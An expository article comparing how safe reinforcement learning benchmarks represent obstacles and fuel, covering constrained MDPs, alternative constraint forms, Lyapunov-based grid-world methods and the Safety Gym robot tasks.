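# Obstacle avoidance and fuel constraints as benchmark settings for safe reinforcement learning

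## Constrained reinforcement learning and the parts of a test task

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In safe reinforcement learning, the program must also keep some measured harm, or its use of some resource, within a limit. Researchers compare safe reinforcement learning methods mostly on two kinds of simulated task: reaching a goal among obstacles and finishing a job on limited fuel. A benchmark is a task that many researchers share, with agreed rules for scoring. The meaning of a benchmark comparison depends on how the designers represented obstacles and fuel as numbers.

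The agent is the learning program. At each step it observes something about the state of its surroundings and takes an action. It then receives a reward, which is a single number, and the state changes, perhaps partly by chance. An episode is one run from start to finish. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions from what it observes. This rule can involve chance, for example by choosing "left" with probability 0.7 and "right" with probability 0.3. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Some authors discount it, multiplying the reward at step t by γᵗ for some γ below 1, so that later rewards count less. If the next state depends only on the current state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process (MDP).

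### The constrained problem

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a second number at each step, the cost, which measures unsafe contact or resource use and stays separate from the reward. Write R for the return of an episode and C for its total cost. The problem is then to

maximise E[R] over all policies, subject to E[C] ≤ d,

where E is the average over the chance in the policy and in the surroundings, and d is the cost limit (several papers call it the budget or the threshold). A task with several kinds of cost has one such inequality for each. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit the framework to Eitan Altman's work of 1999 and treat the limit on expected total cost as the standard case. Part of its appeal is convenience. As Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe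 Reinforcement Learning*, point out, total cost has the same mathematical form as return, so a weighted sum of the two is again an ordinary return, and methods built for ordinary MDPs carry over.

### Two routes to a goal

Suppose an agent must get from a start to a goal and receives a reward of −1 for each move, so the fastest route earns the highest return. A short route takes 6 moves and crosses 2 obstacle cells, while a long route takes 10 moves and crosses none. The agent can pass through obstacle cells, but each entry adds 1 to the cost. The average cost per episode is limited to d = 1, which allows one such entry per episode on average.

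Let p be the probability that the agent takes the short route. On average, the agent then crosses 2p obstacle cells and makes 6p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 4p moves. The limit requires 2p ≤ 1, so p can be at most 1/2. Since a larger p reduces the average number of moves, the best policy takes each route with probability 1/2 and averages 8 moves. No deterministic policy does as well, because always taking the short route breaks the limit and always taking the long route requires 10 moves.

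If the constraint is replaced by a fixed penalty w, subtracted from the reward at each crossing, no value of w makes the even split the only best policy. The short route then returns −(6 + 2w) and the long route −10, so the best policy always takes the short route when w is below 2 and the long route when w is above 2. At w = 2 both routes return −10, but so does every mixture of them, including the one with p = 0.9, which crosses 1.8 obstacle cells on average.

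The value 2 is the Lagrange multiplier of this problem, the weight on cost that balances reward against the limit. Raising the limit by one crossing would cut the average from 8 moves to 6. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains why knowing this weight is not enough to reduce the problem to an ordinary MDP. An ordinary MDP always has a best policy that is deterministic, meaning that it involves no chance. If no deterministic policy solves the constrained problem, optimizing the weighted objective may still produce a policy that fails to solve it, even with the right weight. The post compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves with equal probability, every strategy wins equally often, but only playing the same way leaves the opponent nothing to exploit.

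Outside MDPs, a fixed penalty can fail to give the right answer even as one of several tied solutions. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives the example of minimizing cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε for some ε between 0 and 1. The answer is x = arcsin ε. Adding a penalty c · sin x to the objective instead gives x = π/2, which violates the constraint, for every c below 1, and x = 0, which satisfies it by far more than necessary, for every c above 1. At c = 1 only these two extremes are solutions. In the two-route task, the even split is among the tied solutions because choosing between the routes at random can produce any mixture of the two. Within constrained reinforcement learning, *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) constructs a simple task in which no linear combination of the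 rewards can induce the optimal policy, and addresses the problem by adding the multipliers to the state that the agent observes.

An optimal policy needs very little randomness. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (1989) proves that, with finitely many states and actions and K limits on long-run average cost, some optimal policy randomises in no more than K states. The result assumes that every deterministic policy eventually settles into a single recurring set of states. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) has a similar result for discounted totals, where M limits require at most M more actions than a deterministic policy uses. A single constraint can be enough to require randomising, as in the two-route task, which has one limit and one coin toss, although Kushwaha and colleagues connect random policies with the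 presence of multiple constraints.

Engineers may still reject randomised policies. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* acknowledges that randomised behaviour in a self-driving car raises awkward questions of accountability and explanation. But using only deterministic policies adds 2 moves per episode here, and in general the loss can be as large as the gap between the best and the worst policy. It also makes the problem harder to compute, since even checking whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

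### Other forms of constraint

The coin-tossing policy crosses two obstacles in half its episodes and none in the other half, for an average of one. Limiting the average may be sensible if each crossing represents a scuffed bumper. But if the cost is fuel and the limit is the tank's capacity, this policy meets the limit on average and still runs out of fuel in half its episodes. Researchers have therefore defined stricter constraints, each of which allows a different set of policies on the same two routes.

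A chance constraint limits the probability that C exceeds d: P(C > d) ≤ δ, for some small δ. Only the short route goes over d = 1, so with δ = 0.1 the agent may take it in at most one episode in ten. A related version limits the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, which is equivalent for these two routes. Wachi and colleagues describe this version as hard to solve directly, and most work on it relies on assumptions or approximations. One approximation limits the average number of crossings, because the probability of at least one crossing never exceeds that average. Holding the average to 0.1 therefore guarantees the chance constraint, but here it halves how often the agent may take the short route, from p = 0.1 to p = 0.05.

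Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average total cost over the worst fraction α of episodes. In a formula,

CVaR(C) = min over v of { v + E[max(C − v, 0)] / α },

and the constraint is CVaR(C) ≤ d. On the two routes it works out to 2p/α while p is below α, and to 2 from there on. With α = 0.1 and d = 1 this permits p up to 0.05. With α = 1 the worst fraction is all the episodes, and the ordinary average limit comes back.

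A limit at every state requires E[c(s, a)] ≤ d for each state s that the agent can reach, where c(s, a) is the cost of action a in state s and the average is only over the policy's choice of action. No single move costs more than 1, so d = 1 excludes nothing. Any limit below 1 excludes the short route entirely, because an agent that takes it reaches a cell from which the next move certainly enters an obstacle. Wachi and colleagues define a similar constraint that limits the average cost at each time step, where the average is over whole episodes. A limit of 1/2 per time step allows the coin toss again, because the average cost is p at each of the two time steps when the short route meets an obstacle.

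An almost-sure constraint must hold with probability one: P(C ≤ d) = 1. With d = 1, only the long route satisfies it. Wachi and colleagues show how to turn this limit on the total cost into a limit on each step by keeping a running balance. The balance starts at d, each cost reduces it, and the agent may never incur a cost larger than what remains. With discounting, the balance also needs rescaling at every step. On the short route, the first crossing uses up the balance of 1, so the agent may not make the second. Fuel in a tank that is never refilled works the same way. To make full use of this method, an agent needs to observe the balance, because it cannot work out from its position alone how much cost it has already incurred.

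| Constraint | Formula | Share of short-route episodes allowed | Fewest moves on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | E[C] ≤ 1 | up to 1/2 | 8 |
| Probability of excess | P(C > 1) ≤ 0.1 | up to 1/10 | 9.6 |
| Conditional value at risk, worst tenth | CVaR(C) ≤ 1 | up to 1/20 | 9.8 |
| Limit at every state | E[c(s, a)] ≤ 1/2 for each reachable s | none | 10 |
| Almost-sure constraint | P(C ≤ 1) = 1 | none | 10 |

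The last column supports Wachi and colleagues' general observation that probability-one constraints usually increase safety but lower the return. Two methods with the same reported "limit of 1" may therefore have solved quite different problems. However, Kushwaha and colleagues note that if the cost is 1 on entering a failure state and 0 otherwise, its expected total is essentially the probability of failure (discounted, in their version). With this cost, a designer who ends each episode at the first collision turns an average limit into a chance constraint, perhaps unintentionally.

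### Why keep harm apart from reward

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) makes the fullest case for stating safety as a constraint. The three wrote it at OpenAI and released it with Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. They argue that a designer should specify what the agent is to achieve separately from what it must not do, as engineers do when they set safety requirements for a machine. They find two faults in a fixed penalty. First, nobody can work out before training which penalty will produce the safety level they want. Too small a penalty gives unsafe behaviour, and too large a one may leave an agent that learns nothing. Second, a penalty that eventually leads to a safe policy does nothing to ensure safe behaviour while the agent is still experimenting.

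Ramirez and colleagues make a similar argument for deep learning in general. In their example, a search over penalties needed seven complete training runs to train a neural network with half its connections removed, while a constrained method can do it in one. They also argue that constraints improve accountability, because others can check a stated limit and see when someone relaxes it. Lowering a penalty also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning. Their argument covers only non-negotiable requirements, so a designer who wants to burn less fuel but has no particular limit in mind can still penalize fuel use in the reward.

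The difficulty of choosing a penalty is a stronger argument for constraints than the agent's behaviour during training. Ray and colleagues themselves say that the CMDP framework does not by itself describe how to keep within the limit while learning. Doing so requires a suitable method, and Wachi and colleagues' catalogue of methods lists no theoretical guarantee of safety for several of the best known.

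Ray and colleagues also set out and answer an objection to the whole approach. Much AI safety research starts from the observation that people write reward functions badly, and a function that looks right can reward behaviour nobody wanted. A constrained problem still needs a reward function, and somebody has to write a cost function too. If that person forgets a kind of harm, the agent may cause it while meeting every limit. On this view, constrained learning is "simply moving the alignment problem around", where the alignment problem is how to get an agent to behave as its user intends.

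They reply that constraints are compatible with the usual remedy of learning the specification from human data. Techniques that infer a reward function from people's judgements can also infer a cost function. They conjecture that dividing behaviour into "do"s and "don't"s makes this learning easier by narrowing what the learner has to search through. They also expect costs to transfer between tasks better than rewards. A rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is building, but a reward function for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another.

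The example of the rule against striking people is persuasive, but the paper presents the general claim as a conjecture, and its experiments do not test it because they all use costs that the designers wrote by hand. The objection seems to me strong enough to take seriously, but too broad to count heavily against benchmarks.

A benchmark's cost function is assumed to be correct. If a single crossing would actually wreck the robot, no method trained on the two-route task could reveal that. A comparison can only show whether a method keeps the cost as defined under a given limit, which is easy to check when the cost is recorded separately from the reward.

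### What a benchmark has to fix

A task's designers must make seven choices before anyone can use it to compare methods. Changing any one of them can change which policy is best or whether the task tests anything.

- The layout covers where the start, the goal and the obstacles lie, and whether they move between episodes. Ray and colleagues rearrange theirs at the start of every episode, so that an agent cannot succeed by memorising one path. The starting point matters more than it does in an ordinary MDP, where one policy is best from every start. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows that a constrained problem may have no such policy. If half of all episodes began somewhere with no obstacles nearby, an agent could take the short route every time it started at the fork and still average one crossing.
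- The dynamics determine what each action does, including whether an obstacle blocks the agent or merely costs it something. If moves sometimes slipped sideways into an obstacle cell, even the long route would carry some risk, and an almost-sure limit of zero crossings might leave no policy at all.
- The observations are what the agent can sense. An agent blind to obstacles can still learn the two routes on a fixed map, from the costs it incurs. On a map that changes every episode it has nothing to go on.
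- The reward has to pull against the cost. If the agent earned a point for arriving, however late, the long route would be as good as the short one and the limit would never matter. Ray and colleagues ran methods that ignore cost as well, partly to confirm that high returns in their tasks do not come with safe behaviour for free.
- The cost needs a unit. Counting crossed cells gives the short route a cost of 2. Counting episodes with any crossing gives it a cost of 1, which meets the limit every time, and the best policy then takes 6 moves.
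- The limit needs both a number and one of the forms above. Safety Gym supplies a cost at each step and leaves both of these to the user, so two papers can use the same environment and pose different problems. In their own experiments Ray and colleagues limit the expected total cost to 25 per episode.
- The episode length gives that number its meaning. Their episodes last 1,000 steps, so a limit of 25 permits one unsafe step in 40; with episodes half as long, the same 25 would permit one in 20. Length can also decide whether a safe policy finishes at all: if episodes stopped after 8 moves, the long route would never reach the goal.

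## The grid world with obstacles and a charge for fuel

A grid world is a simulated board of square cells on which the agent moves to a neighbouring cell at each step. DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) introduced a set of these boards, each isolating one safety problem. On the Island Navigation board, the agent must reach a green square as quickly as possible, and *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019) treats any entry into the water as catastrophic. Chow, Nachum and colleagues were motivated by the set but designed their own task in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Their agent may cross a limited number of obstacles and receives a penalty for fuel with every move.

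### The task

The grid has 25 × 25 cells. The agent, which could be a robotic vehicle, starts in the corner at (24, 24) and must reach a goal on the opposite edge at (0, α), where α is a random number between 0 and 24. It can move to any of its four neighbours. With probability 0.05, noise in its sensors or controls sends it to a random neighbour instead. The obstacle density is 0.3, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps.

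Reaching the destination adds 1000 to the return R, and each move subtracts 1 "to account for fuel usage". Each step on an obstacle adds 1 to a separate cost C. The problem is to maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ 5.

Chow and colleagues describe the limit as passing through obstacles at most five times, but their formula limits only the average number of passes. The same paper shows how to instead limit the probability that the agent ever touches an obstacle, by adding one bit to the state to record whether it has already touched one. The grid experiments do not use this version.

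A direct route takes between 24 and 48 moves, depending on the goal, and 36 on average. If the agent ignored the obstacles, it would cross about 11 of them on such a route and make about two random moves. The limit of 5 therefore requires it to avoid roughly half of those obstacles. Most goals have many equally short routes, so the agent can avoid some obstacles without using more fuel.

### Fuel as a price

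The constraint applies only to obstacles. Fuel use is charged in the objective, and the agent cannot run out of fuel. The charge is at most 200 and the reward for reaching the goal is 1000, so an episode returns at least 800 if the agent reaches the goal and −200 if it does not. The charge therefore never makes it better to stay away from the goal, and its main effect is to rank the routes that lead there.

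This is still a useful job, because the obstacle limit matters only if the agent gives up some return for each detour.

The fuel charges are small, however. A detour of 20 moves lowers a typical return of 964 by about 2%, while a change of one percentage point in the probability of arrival affects the average return at least as much as 10 moves do. A graph of average returns on this task therefore shows mainly how often the agent arrives, and little about how well it saves fuel. The task has no hard limit on fuel, which would make it a different problem. The closest equivalent is the 200-step cap, which allows more than four times as many steps as the longest direct route needs.

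### Solving a known grid exactly

If the designer knows the probability of every move's outcome, linear programming finds the best policy exactly. A linear program maximises a weighted sum of unknown numbers that must satisfy linear equations and inequalities. In this one, the unknowns are y(x, a), the average number of times per episode that the agent takes action a in cell x. Write r(x, a) for the expected reward and o(x) for the obstacle cost, which is 1 on an obstacle and 0 elsewhere. The program is to

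maximise Σ y(x, a) r(x, a), subject to

Σ y(x, a) o(x) ≤ d,

Σₐ y(x, a) = s(x) + Σ P(x | x′, a′) y(x′, a′) for every cell x except the goal, and

y(x, a) ≥ 0,

where s(x) is 1 at the start and 0 elsewhere, P(x | x′, a′) is the probability that action a′ in cell x′ leads to x, and the last sum runs over all x′ and a′. The equation says that the agent leaves each cell as often as it enters it, counting the start of the episode as one entry. The solution gives the policy directly: in cell x, the agent takes action a with probability y(x, a) divided by the total of y over all actions in x.

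Writing the problem in terms of visits makes it linear, because expected cost is a weighted sum of visits. Expected cost depends on the policy's probabilities in a more complicated way, since each early choice changes all the later visits.

On the two-route task with 6 and 10 moves, the program reduces to two unknowns, the shares of episodes that use each route. The shares must sum to 1, the short route's share can be at most 1/2, and the program minimises 6 times the short share plus 10 times the long one. The solution is one half each, so the coin toss follows from the optimisation and does not have to be specified in advance.

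Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the same program for discounted totals. They say that always taking the action with the most visits is equivalent if the optimal policy is unique, but this is false when that policy randomises. With a limit of 1.2 on the two-route task, the unique best policy takes the short route 60% of the time. An agent that always took the more frequent route would cross 2 obstacles in every episode, which is above the limit.

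The program has about 2,500 unknowns for the 25 × 25 board. It requires a finite list of cells and actions and a complete model of how the agent moves, but an agent that learns by trial and error starts without such a model.

### The Lyapunov method

Chow and colleagues wanted a method that could also learn without a model and would keep every intermediate policy within the limit. They used Lyapunov functions, an idea from control theory. A Lyapunov function gives each state of a system a number that tends not to rise as the system runs, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. In their method, the number is an allowance for future obstacle cost.

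1. Start from a policy that meets the limit, called the baseline. It could be the policy that minimises obstacle cost. Calculate D(x), the average obstacle cost that it incurs from cell x to the end of the episode.
2. Find the spare allowance, d − D(start), and divide it among the steps. An equal division gives ε = (d − D(start)) / T, where T is the average number of steps the baseline takes.
3. Let L(x) be the average total, from cell x onward, of the baseline's obstacle cost plus ε per step. At the start, L equals d exactly.
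4. In each cell, permit only those action probabilities for which the cell's own cost, plus the average L of the next cell, is at most L(x). This constraint is linear in the probabilities.
5. Among the permitted probabilities, choose those with the highest expected return. The result becomes the new baseline, and the procedure repeats.

Each cell needs only a small linear program with four unknowns. The local constraints ensure that, at every step, the cost incurred plus the allowance passed on is, on average, no more than the allowance the agent had. The expected cost over a whole episode therefore cannot exceed L(start), which is d, the overall limit.

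On the two-route task with d = 1, suppose the baseline always takes the long route. It makes 10 moves with no crossings, so the spare allowance is 1 and ε is 0.1. After one move along the long route, 9 moves and no crossings remain, and L is 0.9. After one move along the short route, 5 moves and 2 crossings remain, and L is 2.5. The constraint at the fork is 2.5p + 0.9(1 − p) ≤ 1, so p, the probability of taking the short route, can rise from 0 to 1/16. Each further round closes one eighth of the remaining gap to the optimum of 1/2. p is about 0.37 after 10 rounds and about 0.47 after 20, and it never exceeds 1/2.

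Chow and colleagues use the equal division for learning. For planning on a known grid, they choose the division that maximizes the sum of ε over all cells, which puts the whole spare allowance on the cell that the baseline visits least.

They prove that every update of a policy within the limit gives another policy within the limit, and that in the version called safe policy iteration the return never falls. A separate theorem says that the permitted set contains an optimal policy, but only if the baseline is already close to one. When no step costs more than 1, the assumption includes the requirement

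2 · T_max · TV(x) ≤ (d − D(start)) / T_max for every cell x,

where T_max is the longest possible episode and TV(x) is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities in x.

The benchmark's numbers make this assumption extremely hard to meet. With T_max = 200 and d = 5, the right-hand side is at most 0.025, so TV(x) can be at most 1/16,000. TV is 1 in any cell where the optimal policy always goes left and the baseline always goes up. The theorem is therefore almost uninformative about this task. Chow and colleagues say that the assumption is hard to verify and that their practical algorithms have no guarantee of optimality. The method can still reach an optimum when the assumption fails, as it does on the two-route task, but how close it comes on a real board has to be tested by experiment.

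### What Chow and colleagues found

In the planning experiments, every method used the true probabilities, and the obstacle density ranged from 0 to 0.5. Chow and colleagues compared safe policy iteration and safe value iteration with the exact linear program, a Lagrangian method and two older approaches that replace the limit with a stricter but simpler condition. All the methods started from the policy that minimises obstacle cost.

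The older approaches stayed within the limit but hardly improved on that starting policy. One of them, the step-wise surrogate, divides the limit of 5 crossings equally over the 200 moves of the longest possible episode, so each move may add at most 0.025 expected crossings. A direct trip of 36 moves can then use at most 0.9 of the 5 crossings allowed.

Safe policy iteration met the limit and performed well at every density. Safe value iteration also always met the limit and was near-optimal when obstacles were sparse, but its return worsened as they became denser. The Lagrangian method was near-optimal in most settings but began to break the limit at higher densities. The paper attributes both the worse returns and the violations to numerical instability.

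The main argument against the exact program was that it was slow. On a 60 × 60 grid, it took over 9,500 seconds, while safe policy iteration took about 1,500 (about 60 iterations of 25 seconds each) and safe value iteration about 5,000. The choice of solver may explain part of this gap, since the only one Chow and colleagues name is SciPy's free routine.

In the learning experiments, the agent had no model of the environment and used neural networks. Chow and colleagues tested two versions of the method, safe DQN and safe DPI, which modify standard methods for learning action values and improving a policy. They ran both with limits of 1 and 5, and the agent observed either its own position or an image of the whole board. Training episodes lasted 100 steps.

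Chow and colleagues also started from a random policy, to make the task harder. The safety guarantee requires a safe starting policy, but a random walk at an obstacle density of 0.3 would be on obstacles for about 30 of its 100 steps. The guarantee can therefore apply only once training has found a safe policy, and even then only if the networks' estimates are accurate. They report that all policies after that point did remain safe. Returns were good, and in some cases similar to those of the same algorithms with no limit.

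The Lagrangian baseline often earned less reward, broke the limit more often during training and was very sensitive to its starting conditions. With a limit of 5 and position observations, it could not stay safe throughout training.

However, the multiplier in this baseline stayed constant during training. Chow and colleagues chose its value by an extensive grid search, training with many values and keeping the best. The search helps the baseline, because the comparison does not count the extra training runs. But a constant multiplier is a fixed penalty, so it cannot rise when the agent starts crossing too many obstacles. In an appendix, a multiplier that adjusted during training did about as badly or worse, which partly addresses this concern. The results are averages over 20 trials, with 80% confidence intervals. These are about two-thirds as wide as the usual 95% intervals, so they make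 the differences between methods look clearer.

### Pits and moving obstacles

Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*, reduced the board to 12 × 12 and replaced the obstacles with pits that cost 10 each, with a limit of 20, or two pits per episode on average. Direct routes are about half as long as on the original board, so the limit is slightly tighter per move, at 0.11 crossings instead of 0.14.

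Their method also turns the overall limit into a constraint on each cell. An ordinary value function estimates the cost still to come from a given cell, and a backward value function estimates the average cost the agent has incurred by the time it gets there. The method requires the sum of the two, counting the current cell once, to stay within the limit, so nobody has to decide how to share out a spare allowance.

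Satija and colleagues prove that each new policy stays within the limit if it differs little enough from the last. On their grid, this means changing at most 1/40,000 of the probability in any cell. Their experiment, however, uses a rule that eliminates actions that would break the constraint and then picks the best of the rest, so when the preferred action in a cell changes, nearly all of that cell's probability shifts at once. Neither their theorem nor Chow and colleagues' optimality theorem covers the grid experiment it accompanies.

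Satija and colleagues see an advantage in comparing successive policies, since the Lyapunov theory depends on closeness to an unknown optimal policy. This is only partly fair, because the Lyapunov method needs that closeness for optimality but not for safety, and Satija and colleagues offer no guarantee of optimality.

Over 20 random seeds, Satija and colleagues' method kept to the limit better than the Lyapunov method, but its return was somewhat lower. Both methods exceeded the limit very early in training because they started from a random policy. Satija and colleagues conclude that no method can be completely safe without some prior knowledge of the dangers, which seems right to me.

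Jeddi, Dehghani and Shafieezadeh (2021), in *Lyapunov-based uncertainty-aware safe reinforcement learning*, reran the original task and found that safe DQN was safe only by the end of training. They report that their own method, which gives the agent a memory and a network that predicts the probability of breaking the limit, was safe even in the first episodes. This is hard to reconcile with Satija and colleagues' argument, since the predictor also has to learn about obstacles from experience. Jeddi and colleagues call their rule for choosing actions risk-averse, but the published settings give uncertainty a weight of −2000 in a score that the agent minimises, so the rule as printed makes the agent prefer uncertain actions.

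Jeddi and colleagues then used a 16 × 16 grid with eight obstacles that move at random. The agent sees only a window of 5 × 8 cells and may hit obstacles up to 10 times. They report that their method found a safe policy, that safe DQN found one only at the end of training, and that the Lagrangian baselines never did.

A limit of 10 hits is very loose on this board. If the obstacles are spread evenly, an agent that ignored them would hit one about every 32 steps and take about 320 steps to reach the limit. A direct trip to the goal takes at most 30. An agent that failed had probably wandered for hundreds of steps without reaching the goal, so the comparison may have measured whether the agents could find the goal more than whether they could avoid obstacles.

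### What small grids can and cannot test

The best reason to use a small grid is that the optimal policy can be computed exactly. Ma and colleagues generated 100 random 8 × 8 boards and solved each one. Their agent learned a model of the board, solved the linear program on that model and added a penalty, whose weight adjusted during training, to the cost of actions it had rarely tried. The agent came very close to the exact optimum, and none of its intermediate policies broke the limit on any board.

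Versions with a fixed weight show why exact checking matters. Their average cost across the boards was below the limit from the second episode onward, but the number of policies that broke the limit kept rising throughout training. The average stayed below the limit because low costs on the safe boards offset high costs on the unsafe ones.

Ma and colleagues say that the result confirms their theory, but they did not use the penalty from their theorem, which they found too cautious to be practical. For an 8 × 8 board with four moves and a 10% risk of failure, the theorem's penalty for an action tried n times is about 10/√n. The experiment used fixed weights that gave a penalty of at most 0.1/√n.

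The method did not stay within the limit on larger problems either. The linear program has to list every state and action, which is impossible when positions are continuous, so Ma and colleagues replaced it with an approximate search. On a simulated running robot, about 2 of 100 training episodes exceeded the limit. On a racing game with images as input, about 93 of 200 did, although the limit there was zero and some early violations were unavoidable.

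*AI Safety Gridworlds* argues that an algorithm that behaves unsafely on a simple board is unlikely to be safe in a complicated real setting. This is a reason to reject methods that fail on a grid, but not to trust those that pass. For Lyapunov methods, Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, list as open problems whether the safety condition still holds when a neural network approximates it and when the agent meets unfamiliar situations. Neither problem arises on a board with 625 cells and an exact model.

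Grids also suit theorists because their guarantees usually depend on the number of states. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) proves that an agent can come within ε of the best return, while exceeding the limit by at most ε, after a number of episodes proportional to S · A · H³ / ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the episode length. For the 25 × 25 board, an error of one crossing gives 20 billion episodes before constants. Never breaking the limit multiplies this by H²/ζ², where ζ measures how much room the limit leaves. These are worst-case bounds, and Chow and colleagues plotted their training runs in thousands of episodes.

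Researchers still used grids in 2025 and 2026, mostly small ones they designed themselves, and minor design choices change what the limit means. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025) uses a 4 × 4 board where an obstacle has a cost of 1 and an ordinary frozen cell has a cost of 0.3, so every step uses up part of the limit, much as fuel would. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) counts blocks twice, as a penalty of 1 in the reward and in a cost with a limit of 0.2, so an agent has a reason to avoid blocks even if it ignores the limit.

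*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) moves fuel from the objective to the costs. On its 10 × 10 board, 20% of the tiles are lava, and each step uses 5% of a full battery charge. The agent incurs a penalty whenever its charge is below 10%, and it can recharge by staying where it is. The longest direct route takes 18 moves, which would bring a full battery down to exactly 10%, so an agent that starts fully charged incurs this penalty only if it makes a detour or slows down.

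The original DeepMind boards are also still in use. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes them all as 10 × 10 grids with obstacles, but *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses boards of 4 × 5, 6 × 6 and 7 × 8 cells, some of which barely involve obstacle avoidance. On one board, a box blocks the way to the goal. Pushing it into a corner earns a visible reward of 45 but only 35 on a hidden measure that includes the irreversible damage, while a careful detour earns 43 on both. The task is difficult because the agent does not observe the harm directly. Chow and colleagues' agent, by contrast, receives a cost at every step on an obstacle.

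Other recent papers pair a grid with a simulated vehicle or robot. *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (2026) reports no violations on a grid or a simulated car task, but an assumption of its theory holds only on the grid. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) gives the agent a continuous position in a maze, with a cost of 1 for each step in a marked cell and a cost limit of 5. The paper compares this maze to the goal task in Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks, but the agent in the maze observes fewer numbers and chooses from a short list of moves.

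## Obstacle avoidance with simulated robots

On a grid, the agent chooses among four moves, and each cell is either blocked or free. A robot has momentum, so it cannot stop or turn at once, and its only information about obstacles comes from its sensors. Safety Gym, which Ray and colleagues released in 2019, sets the obstacle problem for simulated robots of this kind. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) described it as one of the most popular public benchmarks in the field.

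### Robots, tasks and obstacles in Safety Gym

Safety Gym runs on MuJoCo, a physics simulator that calculates how bodies move when forces act on them. It comes with three robots:

- Point moves on a flat plane. One actuator (a simulated motor) turns it and another drives it forwards or backwards.
- Car has two wheels with separate drives and a third that rolls freely. The agent has to coordinate both drives even to go straight.
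- Doggo has four legs with three controls each. Ray and colleagues designed it so that random actions should keep it upright and carry it some distance, which gives an untrained agent something to learn from.

There are also three tasks. In Goal, the robot must enter a circle on the floor, which then moves to a new random place. In Button, it must press the highlighted button among several, and then another is highlighted. In Push, it must push a box into a goal circle. The agent repeats its task until the episode runs out, so anything that saves time lets it earn more reward.

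Five kinds of obstacle can add cost. Hazards are circles on the floor with no physical effect. Vases are small, light blocks that the robot should not touch or move. Pillars are rigid and fixed. Gremlins are objects that move quickly. In the Button task, every button except the highlighted one is also an obstacle. The designers combined these at three levels of density. Level 0 has no obstacles, so researchers can check whether a method can learn the task at all.

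| Task | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | hazards, and one vase that adds no cost | more hazards, and vases that add cost |
| Button | hazards, gremlins and wrong buttons | more hazards and gremlins, and wrong buttons |
| Push | hazards, and one pillar that adds no cost | more hazards, and pillars that add cost |

Combining three robots, three tasks and three difficulty levels gives 27 environments, 18 of which have costs. The layout changes every episode. Ray and colleagues' tools would allow them to set aside separate layouts for testing, but they do not do so. An agent is therefore tested on new arrangements of the kind it trained on, and its score does not show how well it would perform on a more crowded floor.

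### One step of a Goal task

Suppose Point is 2 metres from the goal and heading straight for it at 2 centimetres per step. A hazard 50 centimetres across lies halfway along the path, and the robot has just reached the hazard's edge. The distances and readings are invented, but the sequence is the one Safety Gym uses.

1. The agent receives its sensor readings. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, a later suite built on Safety Gym, list four sensors on Point's body, which measure acceleration, velocity, rate of turning and magnetic field. Each gives three numbers. The agent also has a simulated lidar for each kind of object. A real lidar measures distances with pulses of light. The simulated one divides the directions around the robot into bins and fills each with a number that depends on the objects there. In this case the forward bin is active in both the goal lidar and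 the hazard lidar.
2. The policy turns these readings into an action. For Point, an action is two numbers between −1 and 1, one for driving and one for turning. Say it chooses 0.9 and 0, which means nearly full power and no turn.
3. MuJoCo calculates the movement. The robot is already rolling, so the result depends on its speed as well as on the action. It moves 2 centimetres further and is now inside the hazard.
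4. The agent receives its reward. The benchmark environments pay a small amount for progress towards the goal and a bonus for reaching it. If progress pays 1 per metre, this step earns 0.02.
5. The simulator reports the cost separately, as 1 for hazards and 0 for vases, together with a combined cost of 1.

The lidar makes sensing much easier than it is for a real robot. Each lidar detects a single kind of object, so the agent never has to tell a vase from a pillar. By default, Safety Gym fills the lidar bins by going through a list of the objects. As Ray and colleagues describe it, this procedure does not trace a line of sight, so an obstacle could register even when another one hides it. Users can switch to a version that traces rays.

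Driving through the hazard takes 25 steps and incurs a cost of 25. If the robot is treated as a point, the shortest path around the hazard is only about 6 centimetres longer than the straight line, which adds 3 steps to a trip of 100. Avoidance adds many more steps when hazards lie so close together that the robot must go round a whole cluster or slow down to pass between them, which is why the designers made density the measure of difficulty.

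In Ji and colleagues' version of the tasks, the obstacles hardly hindered an agent that ignored cost. Driving the Point robot, the agent earned a return of 26.3 per episode at level 1 of Goal and 26.4 at level 2, while its cost rose from 48 to 159.

### What a cost of 1 per step counts

In Ray and colleagues' experiments, the combined cost is 1 at every step with any unsafe contact and 0 otherwise. Twenty-five separate one-step contacts therefore give the same total cost as one contact lasting 25 steps, and either total reaches the experiments' limit of 25 per episode.

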